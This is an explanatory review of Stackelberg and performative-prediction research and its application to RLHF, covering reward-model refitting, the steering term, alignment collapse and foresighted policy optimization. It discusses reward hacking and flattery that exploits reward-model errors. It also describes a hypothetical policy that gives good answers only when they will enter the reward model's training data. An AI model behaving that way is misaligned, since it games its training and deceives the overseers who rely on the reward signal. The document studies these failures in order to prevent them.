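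Refitting alone, which requires nothing from the agents, cuts the scorer's loss from 2.0 to 0.40, about nine tenths of the full improvement from 2.0 to 0.25. The rest comes from the reversal of roles and occurs only when the agents have foresight. If they respond only to the current model, as a language model does in ordinary training against its current reward model, the scorer's loss stays at 0.40 however fast the scorer refits.

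The two arrangements with a loss of 0.40 are equal because the agents' budget is fixed. The agents add 2 whatever the weight, so committing to a low weight doesn't discourage manipulation and gains the scorer nothing over refitting. Suppose instead that there is no budget and adding $\mu$ lowers the agents' payoff by $\mu^2/2$. Their best response to a weight $\theta$ is then to add exactly $\theta$, so a lower weight does discourage them. In this variant, which is also an added calculation, the scorer's loss is 0.50 if it is frozen, 0.159 if it refits against shortsighted agents (who ignore the refit), 0.145 if it leads, and 0.097 if it follows foresighted agents. Leading is now slightly better than refitting against shortsighted agents, but following foresighted ones is still best. The agents' gain, after subtracting $\mu^2/2$, is 0.17 when the scorer leads and 0.28 when they lead.

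A less obvious assumption, that the scorer in the regression model has no intercept (a constant it can add to every prediction), matters more. With an intercept, the scorer could keep the weight at 1 and subtract 2 from every prediction, which would cancel a uniform shift completely. Its loss and the agents' gain would then both be zero in either order of play. A frozen scorer would still lose 2.0, so refitting would help even more than it does without an intercept, but reversing the roles would make no difference. The scorer therefore benefits from following only when it can't simply subtract the effect of the manipulation.

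### Foresight and coordination

As in the loan game, holding back requires agents to act together. When the weight is 0.5, a single agent who adds 2 gains 1.0, while each agent who adds 1 gains 0.5. If they all add 2, the weight falls to 0.2.

Research on algorithmic collective action studies groups that coordinate their data to steer a learning system. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions strategies for raising fares on ride-hailing platforms and for getting underrepresented artists more exposure on music streaming services. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points out that free-riding is a common obstacle here too. Imprecise coordination is another. Karan (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group can do worse than one half its size if its members' actions are four times as noisy. It is therefore doubtful that a population of separate applicants could lead. A ride-sharing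 platform's drivers are more likely to, because they can agree on a time to log off.

Foresight isn't enough to make agents lead if the scorer is slow. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study agents who would accept a loss today to mislead the scorer's learning algorithm, but who value each later round at only a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If the scorer waits $D$ rounds before it uses any response, an agent can gain at most

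$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

by misleading it, with payoffs between 0 and 1 per round. For $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.05 after a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0003 after 100. The agents then have almost no reason to depart from their best response to the current model, and the scorer keeps the lead.

The delay slows the scorer's learning, but not by much. In strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a bound on the scorer's total regret that grows like $T^{3/4}$, as it does for a slow decision-maker in the 2021 model, with an extra factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. That factor is about 1.8 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 3.2 for $\gamma=0.99$. The same foresighted agents may thus follow a slow scorer and lead a fast one. A scorer that would rather follow should react quickly, so that the agents see the consequences of their choices while they still care about those consequences.

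### Logistic regression and the simulations

In the logistic regression model, the scorer estimates the probability that an agent's label is 1. Only agents whose true label is 0 manipulate, again within a budget $B$. Proposition 4.2 shows that neither side is worse off when the agents lead, whatever the distribution of the true data.

The proof for the scorer is the min-max argument again. The scorer's loss always rises with $\mu^{\top}\theta$, which the agents maximize, so their best response to any model is the scorer's worst case. The proof for the agents uses the fixed budget. Suppose the agents commit to the manipulation they would have chosen in response to a leading scorer. The scorer's best fit to the resulting data is then the model it would have chosen as leader. Agents who lead therefore always do at least as well as they would have as followers, and sometimes better.

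The proposition doesn't guarantee that either side gains anything, so Zrnic and colleagues ran simulations to see whether either did. They drew 100 agents with one feature each, centered on 2 for label 1 and on −2 for label 0. They ran 50,000 epochs, and the faster player made 200 updates in each. The slower player used the gradient-free search described earlier, and the faster player used gradient descent.

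With a budget of 2, enough to move a typical label-0 agent halfway to the other group, both players did clearly better when the agents led if 10% or 50% of agents had label 1. When 90% had label 1, few agents manipulated, and both orders of play had the same equilibrium. With a budget of 1, the equilibrium was the same for both orders at every share of label-1 agents tested. Even then, both players generally had lower average losses over the run when the agents led, so the order of play can matter before the players reach a shared equilibrium.

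A second set of simulations replaced the budget with a manipulation penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, to check that the budget was not causing the effect. These simulations used two features and 100 fast updates per epoch, again for 50,000 epochs. With $\lambda=1$, both players did better when the agents led. This advantage shrank with $\lambda=20$, and disappeared when $\lambda=20$ was combined with 90% of agents having label 1. In both sets, the scorer gained most from following when manipulation was easy and many agents engaged in it.

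These simulations test the theory under favorable conditions. Each run in the first set gave the faster player 10 million updates, even though the classifier had only one parameter. A single learner with a suitable search procedure represented the agents, so the runs don't show whether a real population would find its equilibrium. Zrnic and colleagues studied which order of play each player prefers only in linear and logistic regression, with agents whose payoff is linear in the manipulation. They leave open the general conditions under which a player should prefer to lead or follow.

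### Contests over speed

In the regression example with a budget of 2, the scorer and the agents both prefer the scorer to be fast and therefore follow, so neither side has a reason to compete for a role. If both preferred to lead, they could end up in the standoff described earlier. If both preferred to follow, they would race to be faster.

Online retailers change their prices at different speeds. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers in the category. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fast firms reacted quickly to the slow firms' changes. The daily firm charged about 10% more than the fastest firm for the same products, and the weekly firms charged about 30% more.

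In the model that Brown and MacKay built to explain these patterns, the slower firm knows that the faster one will undercut it, so it has less reason to start with a low price. Both firms therefore charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously. The faster firm, which follows, charges less than the slower one and earns more. When firms can choose how often to update their prices, each wants a frequency that differs from its rival's, so one firm ends up fast and the other slow.

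Competition over learning rates can end differently. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn, and counts the profits they make while the algorithms learn. Each algorithm shifts toward whichever price currently earns more, and both always end at the low price. In one example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If only one firm sets the low price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3.

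Here a firm gains 1 by undercutting a high-priced rival and 2 by matching a low-priced one, so when one firm cuts its price sooner, the other has a stronger reason to cut too, and both lose the profitable period of high prices. If each firm starts with a 90% chance of setting a high price, they settle on a learning rate of about 0.48. By comparison, a firm's best reply to a rival with a rate of 1 would be about 0.91. More patient firms choose lower rates, but the rate stays above zero, so the interaction doesn't stop. If undercutting a high-priced rival is worth more than matching a low-priced one, each firm always wants to learn faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something caps the learning rate.

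Neither pricing model includes a scorer that fits a predictor to manipulated data, so neither settles what would happen in strategic classification. They do show that a contest over speed need not end in the standoff. The results also depend on the payoffs, and the two models use "slow" in very different senses. Brown and MacKay vary how often a firm can act, while Askenazi-Golan and colleagues vary how far it moves each time.

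### The people being scored

An arrangement that suits both players may still harm others. Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing algorithms raise the five retailers' profits by 10% and cost consumers 4% of their surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. In strategic classification, the people affected are players themselves, but a single average for "the agents" is a poor guide to how any one of them fares.

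*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures one part of this with the social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted. In the loan example, where each extra point costs 9, a cut-off of 50 costs qualified applicants nothing. At 51, an applicant with a real score of 50 has to pay 9. At 52, the lender makes no mistakes, but that applicant has to pay 18 and one with a real score of 51 has to pay 9.

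Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict holds for a broad class of costs. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores manipulation also imposes a higher social burden. Among the cut-offs that trade accuracy against burden efficiently, the one a leading institution chooses has the highest burden. Other Nash equilibria, where they exist, are less accurate but impose a lower burden.

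The burden is also unequal. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The sample doesn't show how hard it is to gain points, but if every point is equally hard to gain, a higher cut-off widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. The gap widens faster if points are also harder for Black borrowers to gain.

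These results don't cover the burden when the agents lead, and Zrnic and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand how that order would affect the population. Their regression model gives a partial answer. In it, agents who lead never manipulate more than agents who follow, but leading doesn't help all of them. With a budget of 2, an agent with a true value of 2 gets a prediction of 0.8 when the scorer leads and 1.5 when the agents do. An agent with a true value of −2 gets 0 when the scorer leads and −0.5 when the agents do. Both predictions are closer to the truth when the agents lead, which helps the stronger agent and hurts the weaker one.

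## Does the result carry over to training a language model?

The argument about speed carries over to RLHF, but most of the guarantees don't. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy makes thousands of updates gives the policy time to adapt to it, just as a rarely updated spam filter gives spammers time to adapt. A difference in speed isn't enough to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader must also account for the follower's reaction when choosing its action. In ordinary RLHF, neither the reward model nor the policy does this.

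### Matching the parts

| Strategic classification | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Scorer's model $\theta$ | Reward model or other judge |
| Agents' combined action $\mu$ | Policy, viewed as a distribution over answers |
| Budget or cost for changing features | KL penalty |
| Agents' gain | Reward model's score minus the KL penalty |
| Scorer's loss | Error in predicting which answers people prefer |
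| Epoch with a slow scorer | Policy updates between two refreshes of the reward model |
| Epoch with a fast scorer | Reward-model updates between two policy updates |

In some ways the theory fits a language model better than it fits loan applicants. The policy is a single learner, so nobody can free-ride on the restraint of others. One developer also usually sets both speeds, by choosing the number of policy steps, the number of refreshes, both learning rates and the KL penalty, whereas the scorer in the 2021 model has to take the agents' pace as given. When one developer controls both speeds, the two learners can't end up in a standoff or a race over them. The developer can also save both models, rerun the training with a different schedule and compare the results, which a bank can't do with its applicants.

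The KL penalty grows as the policy moves further from the reference policy, but it sets no fixed limit on that movement. Agents with a budget of 2 add 2 however little they gain from it, whereas a policy under a KL penalty moves less when the differences in score are smaller. A reward model can therefore reduce how much the policy exploits an easily exploited feature by giving that feature less weight.

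The match is weaker on the scorer's side. A lender learns from repayments who deserved a loan, and the theory assumes such labels are available. A reward model can be trained on new answers only if someone compares them. If a developer updates the reward model at every step using old comparisons, the updates are frequent but don't respond to changes in the policy.

It can also be unclear which learner is faster. Suppose a developer trains the policy until it stops improving, retrains the reward model until it stops improving, and repeats. If each full training run counts as one move, the two move equally often, and speed doesn't determine which one leads. If each gradient step counts as a move, the faster learner depends on how many steps each model needs.

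### The conditions of the theorem

Ignoring constants, the earlier bound on a slow scorer's average excess loss falls below 1 only after $d^2$ epochs, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A reward model with a thousand trainable parameters would need a million refreshes, and one with a billion would need $10^{18}$. Because a developer has access to both models, they could use gradients instead of the gradient-free search, but that would require a different proof.

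The bound also assumes that the scorer's Stackelberg risk is convex, and there is no reason to expect this when both players are neural networks.

The theory also requires each player to have exactly one best response. This is reasonable for the policy, because the KL penalty gives it a single best distribution of answers. It is harder to justify for the reward model, because many reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still disagree about answers the policy has not given yet. The policy's next move may then depend on which reward model the training happened to produce. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, rule this out by assuming the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold globally for large neural reward models.

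### Measuring before the follower has adapted

A leader should judge each choice by its results after the follower has adapted. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) examined what happens when a leader trained by reinforcement learning collects reward before the follower has adapted.

The experiment used a game in which two people choose between two restaurants. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather eat together than apart. The leader gets a reward of 2 if they meet at its favorite and 1 if they meet at the follower's. The experimenters made the follower's reward at the leader's favorite very small, so the follower took a long time to learn to go there. A leader that received reward only after the follower had finished learning found the equilibrium worth 2. A leader that also received reward during the follower's learning did not find it reliably, and if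 it also lost reward when they failed to meet, it could consistently settle on the follower's favorite instead.

The leader can collect less in total from a more valuable response if the follower takes longer to learn it. Suppose the follower needs 10 rounds to learn a response worth 1 per round to the leader and 80 rounds to learn one worth 2, and the leader gets nothing while the follower is learning. Over 100 rounds, the leader collects 90 from the first response and only 40 from the second.

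A developer would make the same mistake by comparing reward models on the average quality of the policy's answers over a whole training run. If only the final policy will be released, only its answers should count. The slow scorer in the 2021 model has a mild form of this problem because it measures its loss at the agents' average action, which includes their early attempts. The error vanishes as epochs get longer, and Zrnic and colleagues note that the scorer can use the agents' last action instead if their actions converge. Gerstgrasser and Parkes add that reward during learning can be a legitimate target when the adjustment period matters, as it does for people who need time to get used to a new rule.

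The same paper warns against a common shortcut, letting the follower continue from its previous position after each update of the leader instead of learning from scratch. In the restaurant game, this could leave both players stuck at the follower's favorite. The 2021 theorem for epochs of constant length depends on this shortcut, but it assumes that the agents' loss has no such traps. A developer can't assume that for a language model, and so has to find out by experiment whether the policy should continue or restart after a refresh.

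In another experiment, which used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader could tell whether the follower was still learning. During the learning phase, the leader played tit-for-tat, copying the follower's last move, which taught the follower to cooperate. After that phase, the leader always defected. This raised the leader's reward, but the result was not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower had adapted to behavior that the leader then abandoned. The counterpart in RLHF would be a policy that can tell which of its answers will go into the reward model's training data and gives good answers only in those cases.

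### A frozen reward model is committed but doesn't lead

A frozen reward model is the slowest possible player because it never updates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists frozen weights and an immutable reward model as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment.

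Commitment helps only a player that has chosen well what to commit to. Write $\mu_0$ for the policy before reinforcement learning. The usual frozen reward model and the reward model that a leader would choose are then

$$\theta_{\text{frozen}}=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\mu_0,\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{leader}}=\arg\min_{\theta}L\big(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta\big)$$

The first reward model is the best fit to the answers the policy gave before training, and the second is the best fit to the answers the policy will give after training against that model. In the regression example, the corresponding losses were 2.0 and 0.40.

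Garrido-Merchán works through the four-cell game from Collina and colleagues with the leader's payoffs rescaled. A leader that freezes on row 1 gets 2, the same as it would get without any commitment. Freezing on row 2 gets it 3, and committing to an even mixture of the two rows gets it 3.5 if the follower breaks its tie in the leader's favor. All three commitments are equally firm, so the differences in payoff come entirely from what the leader commits to.

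The same work treats RLHF as a game in which the designer leads by choosing the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty, and the policy optimizer follows. On this account, reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the designer wanted, is the expected response to a badly specified commitment. A developer acts roughly as a leader by training policies against several reward models, having people judge the resulting answers and keeping the best combination, but not by fitting a single reward model to existing comparisons and freezing it.

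Garrido-Merchán also points out that a leader that can be retrained isn't committed, so whether frozen weights are a credible commitment depends on the training pipeline. This matters only if the policy takes future retraining into account. Ordinary training optimizes the policy as if the current reward model were permanent, so a commitment never to change the reward model would have no effect on the policy.

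### Retraining aims at a stable point

The developer could instead retrain the reward model on each new policy's answers. If this process converges, it reaches a performatively stable point, which is not necessarily the best point a leader could choose. In the variant of the regression example where agents were penalized for manipulation, which is closer to a KL penalty, the scorer's loss was slightly higher when it refit against shortsighted agents than when it led.

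Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, make this objection to iterated RLHF directly. The usual procedure fits each new reward model as if the comparisons had come from a fixed source. But the data depend on the policy, which depends on the reward model, so they call the usual objective incorrect. Let $\nu$ be the reward model's parameters, $\tau$ a sample of the trained policy's behavior, $P_\nu(\tau)$ its probability, and $U_\nu(\tau)$ a measure of how well the reward model does on that sample. Leaving out a regularization term, the gradient that a leader should follow is

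$$\nabla_\nu G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu U_\nu(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[U_\nu(\tau)\,\nabla_\nu\log P_\nu(\tau)\big]$$

Ordinary retraining uses only the first term, which improves the reward model on the current data. The second term accounts for how changing the reward model would affect the policy and therefore the data. It is hard to compute because it involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective.

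In simulated control and robotics tasks, an algorithm with both terms needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task, which shows that the missing term can make a practical difference. However, the experiments did not test language models, and the theory assumes that each reward function has a single best policy.

### A slow policy doesn't use its position

Now suppose the developer refits the reward model fully, with fresh comparisons, after every policy update. The reward model is then the fast player and the policy the slow one, so the policy is in the leader's position. To benefit from leading, the policy would have to learn which behavior earns the most reward after the refit.

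Standard policy-gradient training compares answers using a single version of the reward model and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It doesn't account for how this change in the policy will affect later versions of the reward model. Suppose flattering answers currently score a point too high. The next update makes flattery more common, even though this will lead annotators to mark it down and the refitted reward model to give it a lower score. After the refit, the policy moves toward whatever scores best under the new version.

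Gauthier and colleagues express this by splitting the leader's gradient into the ordinary policy gradient and a "steering" term for the policy's effect on the next reward model. REINFORCE and PPO, two standard algorithms, use only the ordinary policy gradient. Updating the policy more slowly doesn't add the steering term, just as updating one player slowly in the earlier two-number game didn't bring it to the leader's choice. A developer who updates the reward model very often can therefore expect the benefits of refitting, but not the further benefit that the scorer in the regression example got from following foresighted agents.

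### Accurate scores and good answers

Even if every condition held and the reward model reached whichever equilibrium was best for its own objective, the answers could still be bad. The scorer's objective in the theorem is to predict accurately, while a developer wants good answers. A reward model that correctly gives every answer a low score has made no errors, even though the policy is useless.

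The examples in the 2021 paper don't show this difference because their labels never change. But when a language model changes its answers to get a higher score from a reward model, the answers may become worse, or they may become more correct or clearer.

An invented variant of the regression example shows how much this matters. The budget is again 2, but now a share $q$ of every change is a real improvement, so adding $\mu$ to the feature raises the true outcome by $q\mu$. The scorer's best fit becomes

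$$\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)=\frac{1+q\mu^2}{1+\mu^2}$$

With $q=0.05$, agents who follow add 2 to the feature, which gives the scorer a loss of 0.36 and raises the true outcome by 0.10. Agents who lead add only 1.13, because a larger change would make the refitted scorer give the feature less weight. The scorer's loss falls to 0.25, but the true outcome rises by only 0.06. The scorer therefore has a lower loss when it follows, but a developer who cares about the true outcome would want it to lead.

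If $q$ is above one ninth, the order of play makes no difference, because the refitted scorer rewards each change enough that agents who lead also use their whole budget. For example, with $q=0.5$, the true outcome rises by 1 in either order. Letting the agents lead therefore brings a gain only if nearly all of their effort is manipulation, and a developer can't assume that about a language model's training.

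The version of *PARL* for RLHF has a similar limitation, because it judges the reward model by how well it predicts preferences between the policy's outputs. Suppose one policy gives two excellent answers and people are evenly split between them. No reward model can achieve an expected log loss below 0.69 on that pair. If another policy gives one good answer and one bad one, and 90% of people prefer the good one, a reward model can achieve a loss of 0.33. A leader that only minimized this loss would choose the reward model that produced the second policy, even though the first policy's answers are better. *PARL*'s general framework avoids this problem if the designer gives the leader a separate measure of the policy's quality to maximize.

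### Published work disagrees on who leads

*PARL* makes the reward model the leader. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov et al., 2024) instead makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower, and uses nested optimization to search for a Stackelberg equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues also have the language model lead, and call this order the natural one.

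The training objective depends on which model leads. When the reward model leads, training selects reward parameters that will work well on the policy they produce. When the policy leads, training selects a policy whose answers will score well, after the KL penalty, under a reward model refitted to those answers. This second objective agrees with the developer's if the refitted reward model is accurate. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, even a policy that perfectly anticipates the refitting still maximizes an imperfect score.

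In this literature, the leader is the player whose objective includes the other's response, regardless of which one updates more often. The algorithm in *PARL* makes several policy updates for each reward update, so its leader is the slower player, as in the 2021 theorem. But in a small neural-network simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy is the leader and takes 15 gradient steps between reward-model updates. The survey also describes a method called SPAC, which keeps the leader and follower but updates them on a single timescale.

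*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward model with a different opponent. The policy leads, and its opponent is a worst-case distribution of preferences within a set distance of the observed one. This is meant to keep the policy performing well even if some preference labels are wrong. The opponent represents possible errors in the data, so there is no retraining schedule to choose.

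### Two policies in sequence

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), both players are policies. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the prompt and that answer before writing its own. A fixed preference model, or a language model acting as judge, estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. The leader is trained to maximize the probability that its answer is preferred, and the follower is trained to minimize it, each with its own KL penalty.

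The method is designed for preferences that form a cycle, which no single score per answer can represent. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another. The follower learns to answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader therefore wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B, and 25% with C, and without KL penalties it chooses A. Applying the follower repeatedly produces all three answers, and a user can pick the one that suits them.

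The follower learns faster than the leader, so the leader gets a more stable estimate of how the follower will improve on its answers. The game is zero-sum because the two players have the same objective with opposite signs, so a slow leader doesn't need the extra derivative that general games require. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower consistently outperformed the RLHF and Nash equilibrium baselines, and the leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The follower could also improve answers from other models without further training.

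In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the same sequence for a different purpose, which is to find comparisons that people should label. They train several preference models on the same data and measure how much the models disagree about a pair of answers. The slow leader writes an answer that should keep disagreement low whatever the follower does. The fast follower then writes a second answer that makes the disagreement as large as possible.

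In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, training both policies increased the share of pairs on which the preference models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong. The method can miss errors that all the models share, because it looks only for disagreement. The difference in speed is meant to help find useful comparisons. The game doesn't update the preference models, so a developer still has to decide when to retrain them on those comparisons.

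## What happens when the policy ignores the coming retraining?

Ordinary training leaves out the steering term, so the policy is myopic and responds to the current reward model as if it were permanent. Gauthier and colleagues (posted May 2026, revised November 2026) derive the missing term, argue that leaving it out can ruin iterated training, and propose a correction that makes the policy account for future retraining.

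### The steering term

Keep the letters from strategic classification, so that $\mu$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\theta$ for the reward model's, and $L(\mu,\theta)$ for the reward model's loss. Write $J(\mu,\theta)$ for the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. If the developer refits the reward model fully to each policy, a policy that leads should maximize $J(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu))$. By the chain rule, the slope of that objective is

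$$\frac{d}{d\mu}J\big(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu}+\Big(\frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}}{d\mu}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the steering term, which combines the policy's effect on the refitted reward model with that reward model's effect on the policy's score.

There is usually no formula for $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)$, but its slope can be found without one. At the best fit, the slope of the reward model's loss in $\theta$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\mu$ changes. Differentiating that condition, a step called implicit differentiation, gives

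$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}}{d\mu}+\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mu}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}}{d\mu}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mu}$$

In the earlier regression example, the agents add $\mu$ to a feature, the refitted weight is $1/(1+\mu^2)$, and the agents gain $\mu$ times the weight. The ordinary gradient is $1/(1+\mu^2)$ and the steering term is $-2\mu^2/(1+\mu^2)^2$. At $\mu=1$ these are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so foresighted agents stop there. At $\mu=2$ they are 0.2 and −0.32, so increasing $\mu$ further lowers the gain. Myopic agents respond only to the 0.2, so they keep increasing $\mu$ until they run out of budget.

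### What an answer does to later scores

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term as a bonus or penalty on each answer. They use influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with loss $\ell$ on that example, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\Big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

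When the policy gives an answer more often, that answer counts for more in the next round of reward-model training. Following the full gradient is therefore the same as following the ordinary policy gradient with the score replaced by an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the slope of the score with respect to $\theta$, averaged over the policy's answers. The added term is the rate at which the policy's average score would change after a refit if this answer became more common. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 today, but annotators dislike flattery, and training on their judgments would lower the scores of many similar answers. If the added term is −3, the effective reward is 2 − 3 = −1, and a foresighted policy avoids the answer that a myopic one would choose.

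With squared error and no regularization, an answer that the reward model already scores correctly has no influence on it, because the gradient of that answer's loss is zero. If the reward model scores every answer in its training data correctly after the refit, small changes to the policy can't steer it, so myopic and foresighted policies follow the same gradient.

### Alignment collapse

A reward model's score is the true value of an answer plus an error. The optimizer can't separate the two, so each update partly moves the policy toward answers with large positive errors. These answers tend to be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The developer then retrains the reward model on them. Gauthier and colleagues predict what they call "alignment collapse", in which the policy produces poor answers with high scores, and feedback on those answers reinforces the errors.

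The paper gives delay as one explanation for how accurate feedback could reinforce an error. If annotators correctly mark down an overrated answer, retraining should lower its score, but by the time the reward model has corrected that blind spot, the policy may have moved on to a different one.

The paper's simplest simulation shows another route. An output is a list of 50 numbers. True utility peaks at 10 when the first three equal 2 and the other 47 are zero, and falls as the output moves away from that point. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 numbers, and it starts with small random weights on the 47 that should be zero. In an idealized version, the policy best-responds in every round, so its output is always proportional to the weights. When an output turns out better than its score, the update raises all the weights by the same factor, including the weights on those 47, because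 it has no information about which numbers made the output better.

Gauthier and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the step size and starting point, this process stays in the direction set by the initial weights and settles past the best output in that direction. By a rough calculation with the simulation's settings and typical starting weights, that best output has a true utility of about 6, while the output where the process settles has a true utility near 4.

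A linear reward model can't represent a utility that peaks and then falls, so some failure is unavoidable in that task. The main simulation instead uses a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. Outputs have 10 dimensions, and utility again has a maximum of 10, reached when the first two dimensions equal 2.5 and the rest are zero. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on a buffer of 50 samples, five of them new. The standard policy first moved toward the optimum, then drifted away. Repeating the comparison with five random seeds gave the same pattern.

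Using a bigger reward model, with 256 units per layer, largely prevented the collapse, and so did training the reward model on every sample collected since the start. Neither change to the standard method involves foresight. Increasing the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not consistently help. In this task, then, collapse depends on a reward model that is too small for what it has to learn and that loses old data. A developer who sees signs of collapse could try a bigger reward model and keeping all the data before altering the policy's objective.

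### Three forms of the correction

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds the steering term, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the policy's objective. Computing the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each trainable parameter of the reward model, which is infeasible for a large network. It also requires knowing people's true preferences about each candidate answer, because an answer's influence depends on how wrong its score is.

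The relaxed form solves the first problem with three simplifications. It replaces the matrix with the identity, it uses the current reward model instead of the refitted one, and it counts only what training on an answer does to that answer's own score. With squared error and true utility $U$, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

so it penalizes overrated answers and rewards underrated ones. It does so most strongly where the score is most sensitive to the reward model's parameters. When the training data are comparisons, the overrating is the difference between two probabilities. If the reward model gives the policy's answer an 80% chance of beating a reference answer and the true chance is 60%, the answer is overrated by 0.2.

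The lookahead form replaces the true preferences with an estimate, made by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update reduced an answer's lead over the reference answer, the lead was probably too large. In the language-model experiment described below, this estimate had the right sign for 93% of candidate answers, and for over 99% of those overrated or underrated by more than the median amount.

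An earlier version of the paper used a cruder substitute that left out the overrating and penalized only the squared gradient. That penalty discourages any answer whose score is easy to change, even if the reward model underrates it. In blind comparisons with standard training, training with this penalty won 140 times, lost 135 and tied 542.

### How much of the gain comes from foresight?

In both simulations, the relaxed form brought the policy close to the true optimum. However, the relaxed correction contains the true utility. Adding it to the score gives

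$$r-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert^2=(1-k)\,r+k\,U,\qquad k=\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert^2$$

which is a blend of the reward model's score and the quantity the experiment is meant to recover. In the linear simulation, $k$ is 1.2 at the true optimum, so the reward model's own score counts slightly against an output there and the true utility does all the work. The standard policy learns about true utility only through the reward model. Its failure next to the relaxed form therefore shows the value of better information at least as much as the value of foresight.

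The language-model experiment has the same difficulty, because the policy and the reward model updated equally often. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained through a small adapter. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text encoder, with only its final scoring layer trained. A frozen copy of the Llama model replaced human annotators. Training ran for 500 iterations, with one prompt per iteration. The policy wrote eight short candidate answers, the method under test selected one, and training made that answer more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the selected answer and one written by the frozen Llama. Both models accumulated gradients over four iterations before each update.

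After training, each model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which method had produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed form against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead form against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
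| Relaxed form against lookahead form | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed form clearly beat standard training, but it used the frozen Llama's preferences to choose among the eight candidates, and standard training had no access to them. A fairer baseline would also choose using those preferences, but without any steering correction.

The lookahead form needs no such access, so it is the better test of a method that a developer could use. Its advantage is small. The *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All the models were trained with a single random seed, so the test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs. On the 59 adversarial questions, the lookahead form won 21 and lost 17, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

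The stand-in for human preference is also odd, because it rates an answer by the probability the original Llama assigns to each word. The policy started as that same model, so correcting it toward these preferences may help partly by keeping it near its starting point, as a KL penalty does. The reported results compare the three trained models only with each other, so they don't show whether standard training caused collapse, which would mean making the answers worse than they were before training.

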